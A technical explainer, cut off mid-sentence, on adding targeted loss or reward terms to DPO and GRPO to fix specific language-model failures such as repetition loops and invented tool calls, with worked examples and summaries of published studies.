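# Adding targeted losses to DPO and GRPO to fix specific failures in language models

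## How DPO and GRPO train a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two standard methods for shaping a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Developers usually pick one as the main method for setting the model's general behaviour, then find that a particular fault remains. For example, the model may repeat itself without end, invent tool calls, flatter the user or refuse harmless requests. Such a fault is a failure mode if it recurs and people can recognise it and measure its rate. A targeted objective is an addition to training (a loss term, a reward term or a short extra stage) aimed at one failure mode.

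One example of a specific failure is endless repetition, in which a model works sensibly through a hard problem, then repeats a phrase until it reaches its output limit. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model looped in 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts. Most of its answers did not loop, so a developer would not want to retrain all of the model's behaviour. The developer can instead add a targeted objective, an extra training signal that depends only on looping, while the main method continues to teach everything else. Liquid AI trained the model at the single token where each loop starts and reports a rate of 1.4% afterwards. Both figures are the company's own.

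Even for a fault as obvious as repetition, the measured rate depends on which outputs count as loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops, soft loops, outputs that use up the token budget without locking into word-for-word repetition, and outputs that a detector flagged as loops but that ended normally. In one set of eight long runs with a modified 31-billion-parameter model, none fell into a tight loop but four fell into soft ones, so counting only tight loops would have made the fix look complete.

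One can also intervene while the model is generating text, without changing its weights. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) does this with a statistical detector that predicts when the model will start to loop, but lists as a limitation that the detector does not remove the cause of the looping. Removing the cause requires training, and therefore some understanding of what training adjusts.

### Tokens, example answers and preference pairs

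A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. DPO uses this sum, while GRPO uses the individual terms.

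Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star$ the example answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its current weights $\theta$. The loss falls as the example's tokens become more probable. Nothing in it marks any particular answer as bad.

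A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers that a human or another model has ranked. The preferred answer is called the chosen answer, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected answer, $y_r$.

Training on preferences can move a model far from where it started, so developers keep a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this training, usually the SFT model. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from the reference model's. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the current model writes. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. The penalty is useful because a learned scorer is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because a model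 trained without some restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### DPO and one worked pair

Before DPO, developers turned preference pairs into behaviour in two steps. They fitted a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high scores $r(x,y)$ under a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

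Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the known exact solution to this problem,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which makes the solution hard to use as it stands. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

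$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the remaining formula contains only the model in training and the reference model:

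$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the stored pairs.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one pair, training has brought the chosen answer's log-ratio (the first logarithm in the formula) to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is $-\ln 0.622 \approx 0.474$. When training began, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

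The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, raises the log-probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$. Its size is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, about 0.38 for the pair above, and would be about 0.62 for a pair with a margin of −0.5, so pairs in the wrong order get the strongest correction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor can make the model degenerate.

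With $\beta = 0.5$, the two log-ratios need to differ by only 1 to produce the margin of 0.5, compared with 5 in the example. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model has to move from the reference model to reach a given loss. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that the dataset and $\beta$ together determine how far DPO ends up from the reference model, whereas online reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples at every step. He also notes that the loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.474 as +2 and −3, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training, which is called likelihood displacement.

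### GRPO and one worked group

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The algorithm it modifies, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict the reward to expect, as a baseline against which to judge each answer. GRPO takes its baseline from the model's own samples. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, a scorer gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the advantage is

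$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. In the basic version every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, whatever that token contributed.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a sum and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer's is $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (This standard deviation uses the sum of squared deviations divided by four. Software that divides by three gets advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, and the DeepSeekMath formula does not specify which to use.) If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

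For answer $i$, which is $T_i$ tokens long, GRPO then computes

$$J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

and training maximises the average of $J_i$ over the group and over all prompts. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token now divided by the probability of that token when the model wrote the answer. The clip keeps one batch of samples from moving the model too far. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in the correct answer above adds more to the objective as $\rho$ rises to 1.2, where its contribution reaches about 2.08 and stops growing. A token in a wrong answer raises the objective as its probability falls, but only down to $\rho = 0.8$. If that token instead becomes more probable, the minimum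 keeps the full negative value and the clip gives no relief.

The factor $1/T_i$ is relevant to looping because it averages over each answer's tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens therefore receives a sixteenth of the push it would receive in a wrong answer of 500 tokens.

In the DeepSeekMath run, the model wrote 64 answers to each question drawn from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and the KL coefficient was 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. A learned reward model scored the answers. Much later work uses a program instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 project gave the method that name in 2024 and the DeepSeek R1 model made it popular in 2025. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty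 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the basic form, in which a verifier gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the known solution and 0 to any other.

DeepSeekMath puts the KL penalty directly in the objective, where it does not affect the advantages, while the usual PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward. Some recent versions of GRPO omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. Anyone adding a new reward to GRPO therefore has reason to check whether a reference model restrains the training.

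### Where a targeted objective can go

DPO needs stored preference pairs and the reference model's probabilities for them. It generates no text during training, and a developer can reuse a public preference dataset, although the original recipe samples both answers from the reference model. GRPO needs fresh answers from the current model at every step and a scorer that can grade each one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO saves memory by omitting PPO's value network, but that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because it calculates an answer's advantage relative to the other answers to the same prompt.

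To train against a fault such as looping with DPO, a developer needs preference pairs in which the rejected answer loops. Without them, the loss contains no direct evidence against looping. With GRPO, the fault has to appear in the model's samples and also change their scores. A model that loops on one prompt in a thousand will rarely produce a looped sample to score, and a checker that tests only the final sum gives a looped answer the same 0 as an ordinary mistake.

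A developer can attach a targeted objective in three places. One is the loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is something computable from the model's probabilities, such as the probability of a token that would continue a loop, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Training follows the gradient of the sum, so the two parts pull on the same weights at the same time.

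A penalty can also be added to the reward in GRPO. If the scorer subtracts 0.5 from any answer that loops, and the fourth answer in the worked group loops, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the advantages become about 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. The looped answer now gets by far the strongest push downward, as intended. But the penalty also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the advantages of the two ordinary wrong answers move from −0.58 to −0.23, even though the answers themselves are the same. A separate term in the loss would not change these advantages.

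The last place to add a targeted loss is a separate stage, with its own data and loss, before or after the main method. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes a preference stage that finds tokens that tend to start loops in particular contexts and moves probability away from them. The Jais Team (2026) trained *Jais 3*, a family of Arabic-centred models, with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) between SFT and RLVR. This loss changes the model's preference at one token position. A separate stage leaves the main method's formula unchanged, but later training can undo its effects.

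### Unlikelihood training and InstructGPT

Both halves of the idea, pushing down one fault and holding everything else in place, are older than DPO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, took on repetition. They argued that much of the fault lay in the standard training loss, which rewards probability on the correct next token and never singles out a repeated token for punishment. Their objective adds a term that does:

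$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first part is ordinary next-token training. The second part grows as the model gives more probability to the tokens in $\mathcal{C}^t$, the set of tokens in the preceding text except the correct next token. The weight $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$ above.

They also built a version that works on whole passages. The model continues a piece of text by always taking its most probable token, a program marks each token that belongs to a repeated phrase, and the loss lowers the probability of those tokens. The negative examples come from the model being trained, so they are what later work calls on-policy data. They fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, about half on the new loss and half on the original.

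On Wikipedia text, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the baseline model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human writing. The token-level term reduced this to 28.3%, and adding the passage-level stage reduced it to 5.8%. With both, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting held-out text where lower is better, rose slightly from 25.64 to 26.72. Applied alone to the baseline model, the passage-level stage reduced repetition to 13.7%, with a perplexity of 25.42, slightly better than the baseline's.

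Welleck and colleagues derived that, with $\alpha = 1$, the gradient of the token-level term raises every other token, sensible or not, once the unwanted token holds more than half the probability. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) later criticised the term mainly because it can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. Probability taken from one token must go to others, and the loss has only limited control over which ones.

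Repetition then became less of a problem for a few years. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) attributes the improvement to better instruction data and larger models. It finds that severe looping returned with reasoning models, which learn from long worked solutions full of backtracking and rechecking.

The other precedent concerns side effects, changes for the worse in behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models with PPO against a learned reward model, and saw performance drop below that of the original GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Their remedy was to mix ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning:

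$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The bracket contains the reward and its KL penalty. The term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps text from the original training data probable. It is an early example of an anchor term, an added term that keeps the probabilities of chosen answers or unrelated outputs near their earlier values. This one does so indirectly.

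Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, raising $\beta$, a setting already in the formula, to keep the model closer to the SFT model everywhere. The reward fell significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD, the two reading tests they used for the comparison, never fully recovered. A suitable $\gamma$ reversed the drop on both tests with little loss of reward. Across the wider set of tests, mixing in pretraining text reduced every regression, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that pretraining text contains undesirable behaviour, and that a term that keeps such text probable may make that behaviour more likely.

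## Why the main method leaves some failures in place

If a fault remains after DPO or GRPO, the developer needs to know why before choosing a loss to remove it. If the fault seldom appears in the model's samples, different prompts may be enough to fix it. If DPO itself made the fault worse, the developer needs to examine the preference pairs first. Most of the causes show up in metrics that can be logged during training.

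### Faults too rare or too common for GRPO

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it can act on a fault only when some answers in the group have it and others do not. Suppose the scorer gives 0 to any answer with the fault and 1 to any answer without it, and the fault appears in a fraction $p$ of the model's answers to a prompt. The probability that all $G$ rewards in a group are equal, which *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) derives for any reward of 0 or 1, is

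$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of groups that carry a signal about the fault:

| Rate of the fault | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a fault appears in 0.01% of answers, a developer sampling 16 answers per prompt would see it in about one group in 625. A fault that appears in every answer gives no signal, however many answers the model writes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards are equal, the part of the GRPO objective that depends on reward has zero gradient. The only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if the run uses one, and it pulls the model towards a reference model that may have the same fault.

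Rare faults also produce weak updates in the groups that do carry a signal. If one answer in 16 has the fault, its advantage is about −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. The faulty answer's advantage is large, but the update for the whole prompt is small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update's size scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ answers succeed. This is 0.24 for one failure in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds the signal strongest when half the answers succeed.

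A developer can detect this problem by logging the fraction of prompts whose answers differ in reward, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines for this purpose. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. The developer also has to count the fault separately from the overall reward, because in a mathematics run, rewards may differ in most groups because some answers are wrong, while no answer in them loops.

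The average rate can also mislead. If a fault at 1% overall appears in 1% of the answers to every prompt, 15% of groups of 16 will contain answers both with and without the fault. If it instead appears in every answer to 1% of the prompts, no group will. The developer therefore needs the rate per prompt. Liquid AI measured a 10.2% looping rate on hard prompts. If spread evenly, that rate would put at least one loop in about 82% of groups of 16, so rarity would be a poor explanation for the fault.

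*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several remedies for groups in which every answer gets the same reward. One method discards such groups and samples again, another gives more weight to tasks where progress is possible, and a third computes non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. If the model hardly ever shows a fault, none of these will make it appear in the samples. The developer has to find prompts that provoke it or keep a store of bad answers, and one of the surveyed methods maintains a pool of hard negative cases. If every sample has the fault, the model instead needs examples of answers without it, which SFT can supply.

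### One advantage for thousands of tokens

Even when a faulty answer appears and gets a low reward, GRPO does not identify which part went wrong. Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens and starts to loop at token 3,000. The 2,999 sensible tokens before the loop get the same negative advantage as the token that began it.

Comparing answers within a group corrects some of this. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every answer had the same opening and the same length, the updates to that opening's probability would cancel. Real answers differ in wording and length, so the updates to sensible text cancel only on average over many prompts.

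Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, describe a model that had to count the odd primes below 30. The right answer is 9. One response correctly listed the primes and explained that it needed their intersection with the odd numbers, but then left out 29 and answered 8. GRPO penalized the correct explanation along with the slip. In other cases, the response marked wrong had the right number in the wrong format.

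Dropping the penalty on wrong answers altogether can lower accuracy. When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model only on answers with positive advantages, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. They then tried a selective method called NTHR, which estimates how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would also lower the probability of the right answers in the group. The estimate depends on how similar the model's internal vectors and prediction errors are at that token and at tokens in the right answers. Tokens whose estimate is above a threshold get a smaller penalty. With NTHR, the average score was 41.9%.

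NTHR had a higher average score than GRPO in all five comparisons, on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% on the 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from the two smallest tests, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. On the other three tests, two scores fell and one rose slightly. The results are therefore better evidence for the diagnosis than for the size of the benefit.

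Coarse credit is a likely cause when the faulty answers are mostly good and their sensible parts closely resemble the good answers to the same prompt. The likely remedy is then a penalty on particular tokens or steps. If one can find the token where a fault starts, a loss at that position avoids the problem.

### Chosen answers that become less probable

DPO can also leave a fault in place because its loss can fall while the chosen answer loses probability. In the earlier example with log-ratios of −1 and −6, the chosen answer has fallen to 37% of its original probability and the rejected answer to about 0.25%. The probability they lost has gone to other answers, which may not appear in any preference pair.

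Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this likelihood displacement in about the simplest setting possible. They used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO to prefer one single-word reply over another. At the worst point of training, the preferred word's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

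They attribute this to the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into logits. Raising "No" relative to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between the two words' vectors, so the logit of any other word whose vector points that way rises too. As a drastic simplification, each word's vector could be a single number for how affirmative the word is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, so training moves the state in the affirmative direction. One unit of movement changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2. If the probabilities started at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, they become about 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but the model has also become far more likely to answer "Yes".

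The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. Refusals were labelled as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one of two similar refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

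To find the responsible pairs, they derived a score called CHES. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer and $H_r$ the same sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss, so looking for pairs with similar wording is a poor substitute.

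Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another good answer, which Razin and colleagues suggest often happens in general instruction training. A developer should therefore log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately and, if the chosen ones fall, read new samples to see what the model produces instead.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses SFT, DPO and GRPO in one framework and uses the term "squeezing effect" for a related result of improperly lowering the probability of answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues describe it as negative gradients shifting probability towards answers the model is already confident in. For models that process images as well as text, *ACPO* (2026) shrinks the gradient on the rejected answer so that it lowers the chosen answer's probability less. Another remedy is an anchor term on the chosen answer.

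### The same effect in GRPO

GRPO can also fail to make correct answers more probable, even though it samples its answers from the current model. Deng, Ren and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions, made a single GRPO update on one question, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model before the next question. On many questions the correct answers gained very little, and with one 1.5-billion-parameter model a significant share became less probable. Removing the penalties on wrong answers made the gains much larger in most cases, which suggests that those penalties were the cause.

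In longer runs with tools, the damage can build up. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by querying a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO penalized those good searches along with the failures that followed. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability of correct answers declined while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. The decline then accelerated, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

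The proposed remedy, LLDS, is itself a targeted objective. It applies to answers with an advantage of zero or more, acts only when the model's total probability for a step in such an answer has fallen, and penalizes only the tokens whose probability fell. With a weight of 0.01, one run collapsed around step 220 instead of step 200, and with a weight of 0.2 it did not collapse. On seven question-answering tests, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The baseline figures come from earlier published runs, at their best checkpoint before collapse, so the collapse does not inflate the gain. The remedy's success supports the explanation, though a term that limits how far probabilities can fall might also steady training for other reasons.

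### Preferences that a model cannot express

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that this can make DPO reverse a preference even with unlimited, error-free data and perfect optimization.

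They show that DPO looks for the closest match to the true rewards among the rewards the model can express. It chooses the expressible reward function $r$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{a,a'} \,\|\, p^{\,r}_{a,a'}\big),$$

where $p^*_{a,a'}$ is the true probability that answer $a$ beats answer $a'$, $p^{\,r}_{a,a'}$ is the probability implied by $r$, and $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares them. If the model can express the true rewards, the counts do not matter. If it cannot, common comparisons get a good fit at the expense of rare ones.

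The example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Changing $\theta$ can raise A's probability only by lowering B's.

With $\beta = 1$, if nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets $\theta = 1$ to match the true reward difference of 1 in A's favor. A then has a probability of 67% and B, the best answer, only 9%, so the average reward falls to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B instead, DPO sets $\theta = -0.5$, B rises to 51% and the average reward is 2.20. When B is compared equally often with A and with C, the reversal begins once A and C are compared about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs.

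The result is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer at least gains relative to the rejected one. Here the model comes to prefer A to B, even though every comparison between them follows the true rewards. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan said that there is in general no way to predict whether a dataset will produce a good or bad outcome. The argument implies that if someone adds a few hundred pairs about one fault to a large preference dataset, the common pairs could outweigh them.

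The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an adjustable offset $\delta$. It adds $\delta_c - \delta_r$ to the margin inside the DPO loss, and a second term penalizes the size of the average of $\delta\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all the answers. The offsets can then account for the part of the rewards that the model cannot express, but not for the part that the weights should learn. In the example, the penalty forces A and B to have the same offset and leaves C's free. C's offset accounts for the comparisons with C, so the comparison between A and B determines the weight $\theta$. The result is $\theta = -0.5$ however often each pair occurs, as long as the data contain all of them.

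Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. Before training, Llama3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPOP, a DPO variant with an anchor term, reached 32.6%. The gap was smaller when they trained on some of MMLU-Pro's questions and tested on others. DPO then scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. However, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback ranked the correct option above a wrong one more often with IPO, another DPO variant, than with AuxDPO.

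AuxDPO also had a clear advantage over DPO when training was limited to the last layer or a small LoRA adapter, which fits the argument about limited capacity. But the main comparisons did not vary how often each pair occurred, so they do not show that reversals driven by frequency caused DPO's lower scores. They also did not measure the rate of any particular failure. A developer who suspects that pair frequency is the cause can change the proportions of the pairs, retrain, and check whether the model's ranking of held-out answers changes. If it does, rebalancing the data or training more of the weights may help without a new loss.

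### When a cheaper remedy is enough

Decoding settings are the easiest thing to change, because changing them doesn't alter the weights. One such setting is temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the least likely token's probability from about 9% to 1.6%. If a fault begins with an unlikely token, such as a stray character that breaks a tool call, a lower temperature may prevent most cases. But if the most likely token starts the fault, a lower temperature makes the fault more common. A developer can check which happens by running the same prompts at several temperatures. Changing the settings works only where the developer controls them, so it suits a company's own service better than a model whose weights anyone can download.

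Better data has the strongest published support, which comes from the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and trained with ordinary DPO, which prevented the collapse in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but the filtered data raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals drop again. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers did not cause displacement either. The experiment covers one behaviour and two fairly small models, but it is a good reason to inspect the pairs before changing the loss, especially if many pairs contain two answers that both have the fault or both avoid it.

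Continuing with the main method makes sense when the scorer already penalizes the fault, the fault appears in a good share of the answers to each prompt, and its rate is still falling from one checkpoint to the next. GRPO can then learn from many groups that contain both faulty and fault-free answers. Larger groups can help with rarer faults. At a fault rate of 1%, going from 16 to 64 answers per group raises the share of these useful groups from 15% to 47%. At 0.01%, the same increase still leaves more than 99% of groups without a signal. Progress also slows as the fault becomes rarer, because the typical spread of rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, falls from 0.5 at a fault rate of 50% to 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. GRPO can therefore reduce a common fault quickly, but more of the same training removes the small remainder only very slowly.

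## Training against one failure with a modified DPO loss

When simpler remedies don't fix a fault, a developer can run DPO on preference pairs built around it. The developer first defines the fault so that a program or a judge can count it, then samples answers from the model and labels them in pairs. After adding pairs in which the same behaviour is right, the developer chooses the loss. The loss comes last because adding a term to it can't supply comparisons missing from the data.

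### Building the pairs

A tool call is a structured request that a model writes to run code, search the web or use some other outside program. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, counts a call as invented if the model attempts it when the system message (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) declares no tools. A program can apply this definition by searching the output for anything in the format of a call. The definition is narrow, however, and doesn't cover a model that has only a calculator and uses it to look up the weather.

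Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) cover that case too in *The Reasoning Trap*. They collected requests that each need one particular tool from a set of 296, then withheld that tool. They gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, and a language-model judge flagged responses that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, failed on 34.8% of the requests with no tools and 54.7% with an irrelevant one, so a developer who measured only the no-tools case would miss the more common failure.

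Next, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model in training. Faulty answers from another model are less useful because the model in training may rarely write them, and making them even less likely would then change little. NVIDIA's team sampled 32 answers per problem. If a fault occurs in 8% of answers to every prompt, 32 samples will include at least one faulty answer for about 93% of prompts. If it occurs in 1% of answers, they will include one for about 28% of prompts.

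If $k$ of a prompt's 32 answers are faulty, there are $k(32-k)$ ways to pair a clean answer with a faulty one. That gives 31 pairs when one answer is faulty and 256 when half are. Keeping every pair would let a few prompts dominate the data, so it makes sense to cap the number of pairs per prompt.

A pair of answers shows a fault most clearly when the answers differ only in that fault. If the rejected answer also contains a wrong result, the model may learn about the result and little about the fault. But closely matched answers can also have similar internal vectors in the model, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs cause the most likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers lose probability. Developers who use closely matched pairs therefore have a particular reason to choose a loss that keeps the chosen answers from losing probability.

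The data also need pairs in which the same behaviour is right. A model trained only on examples where calling a tool is wrong could learn never to call one. Yin and colleagues included both kinds of pair. When the tool was missing, the model admitted this in the chosen answer and invented the tool and its output in the rejected one. When the tool was available, the model called it in the chosen answer and evasively refused to help in the rejected one. NVIDIA also included problems with tools available, but labelled those answers only by whether the final result was correct, which rewards a tool call only when it helps the model reach the right result. Safety training needs the same balance between harmful and harmless requests.

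### Keeping the chosen answers probable

The simplest protection is an SFT term on the chosen answer, which many papers call a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

The SFT term rises whenever the chosen answer loses probability, even if DPO's margin grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, gives the term a weight of 0.2 to stabilize training. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) uses the same weight and describes the term as crucial for performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling family of models, uses 0.05.

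Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show how easily this term can take over. The total push on the chosen answer's log-probability is
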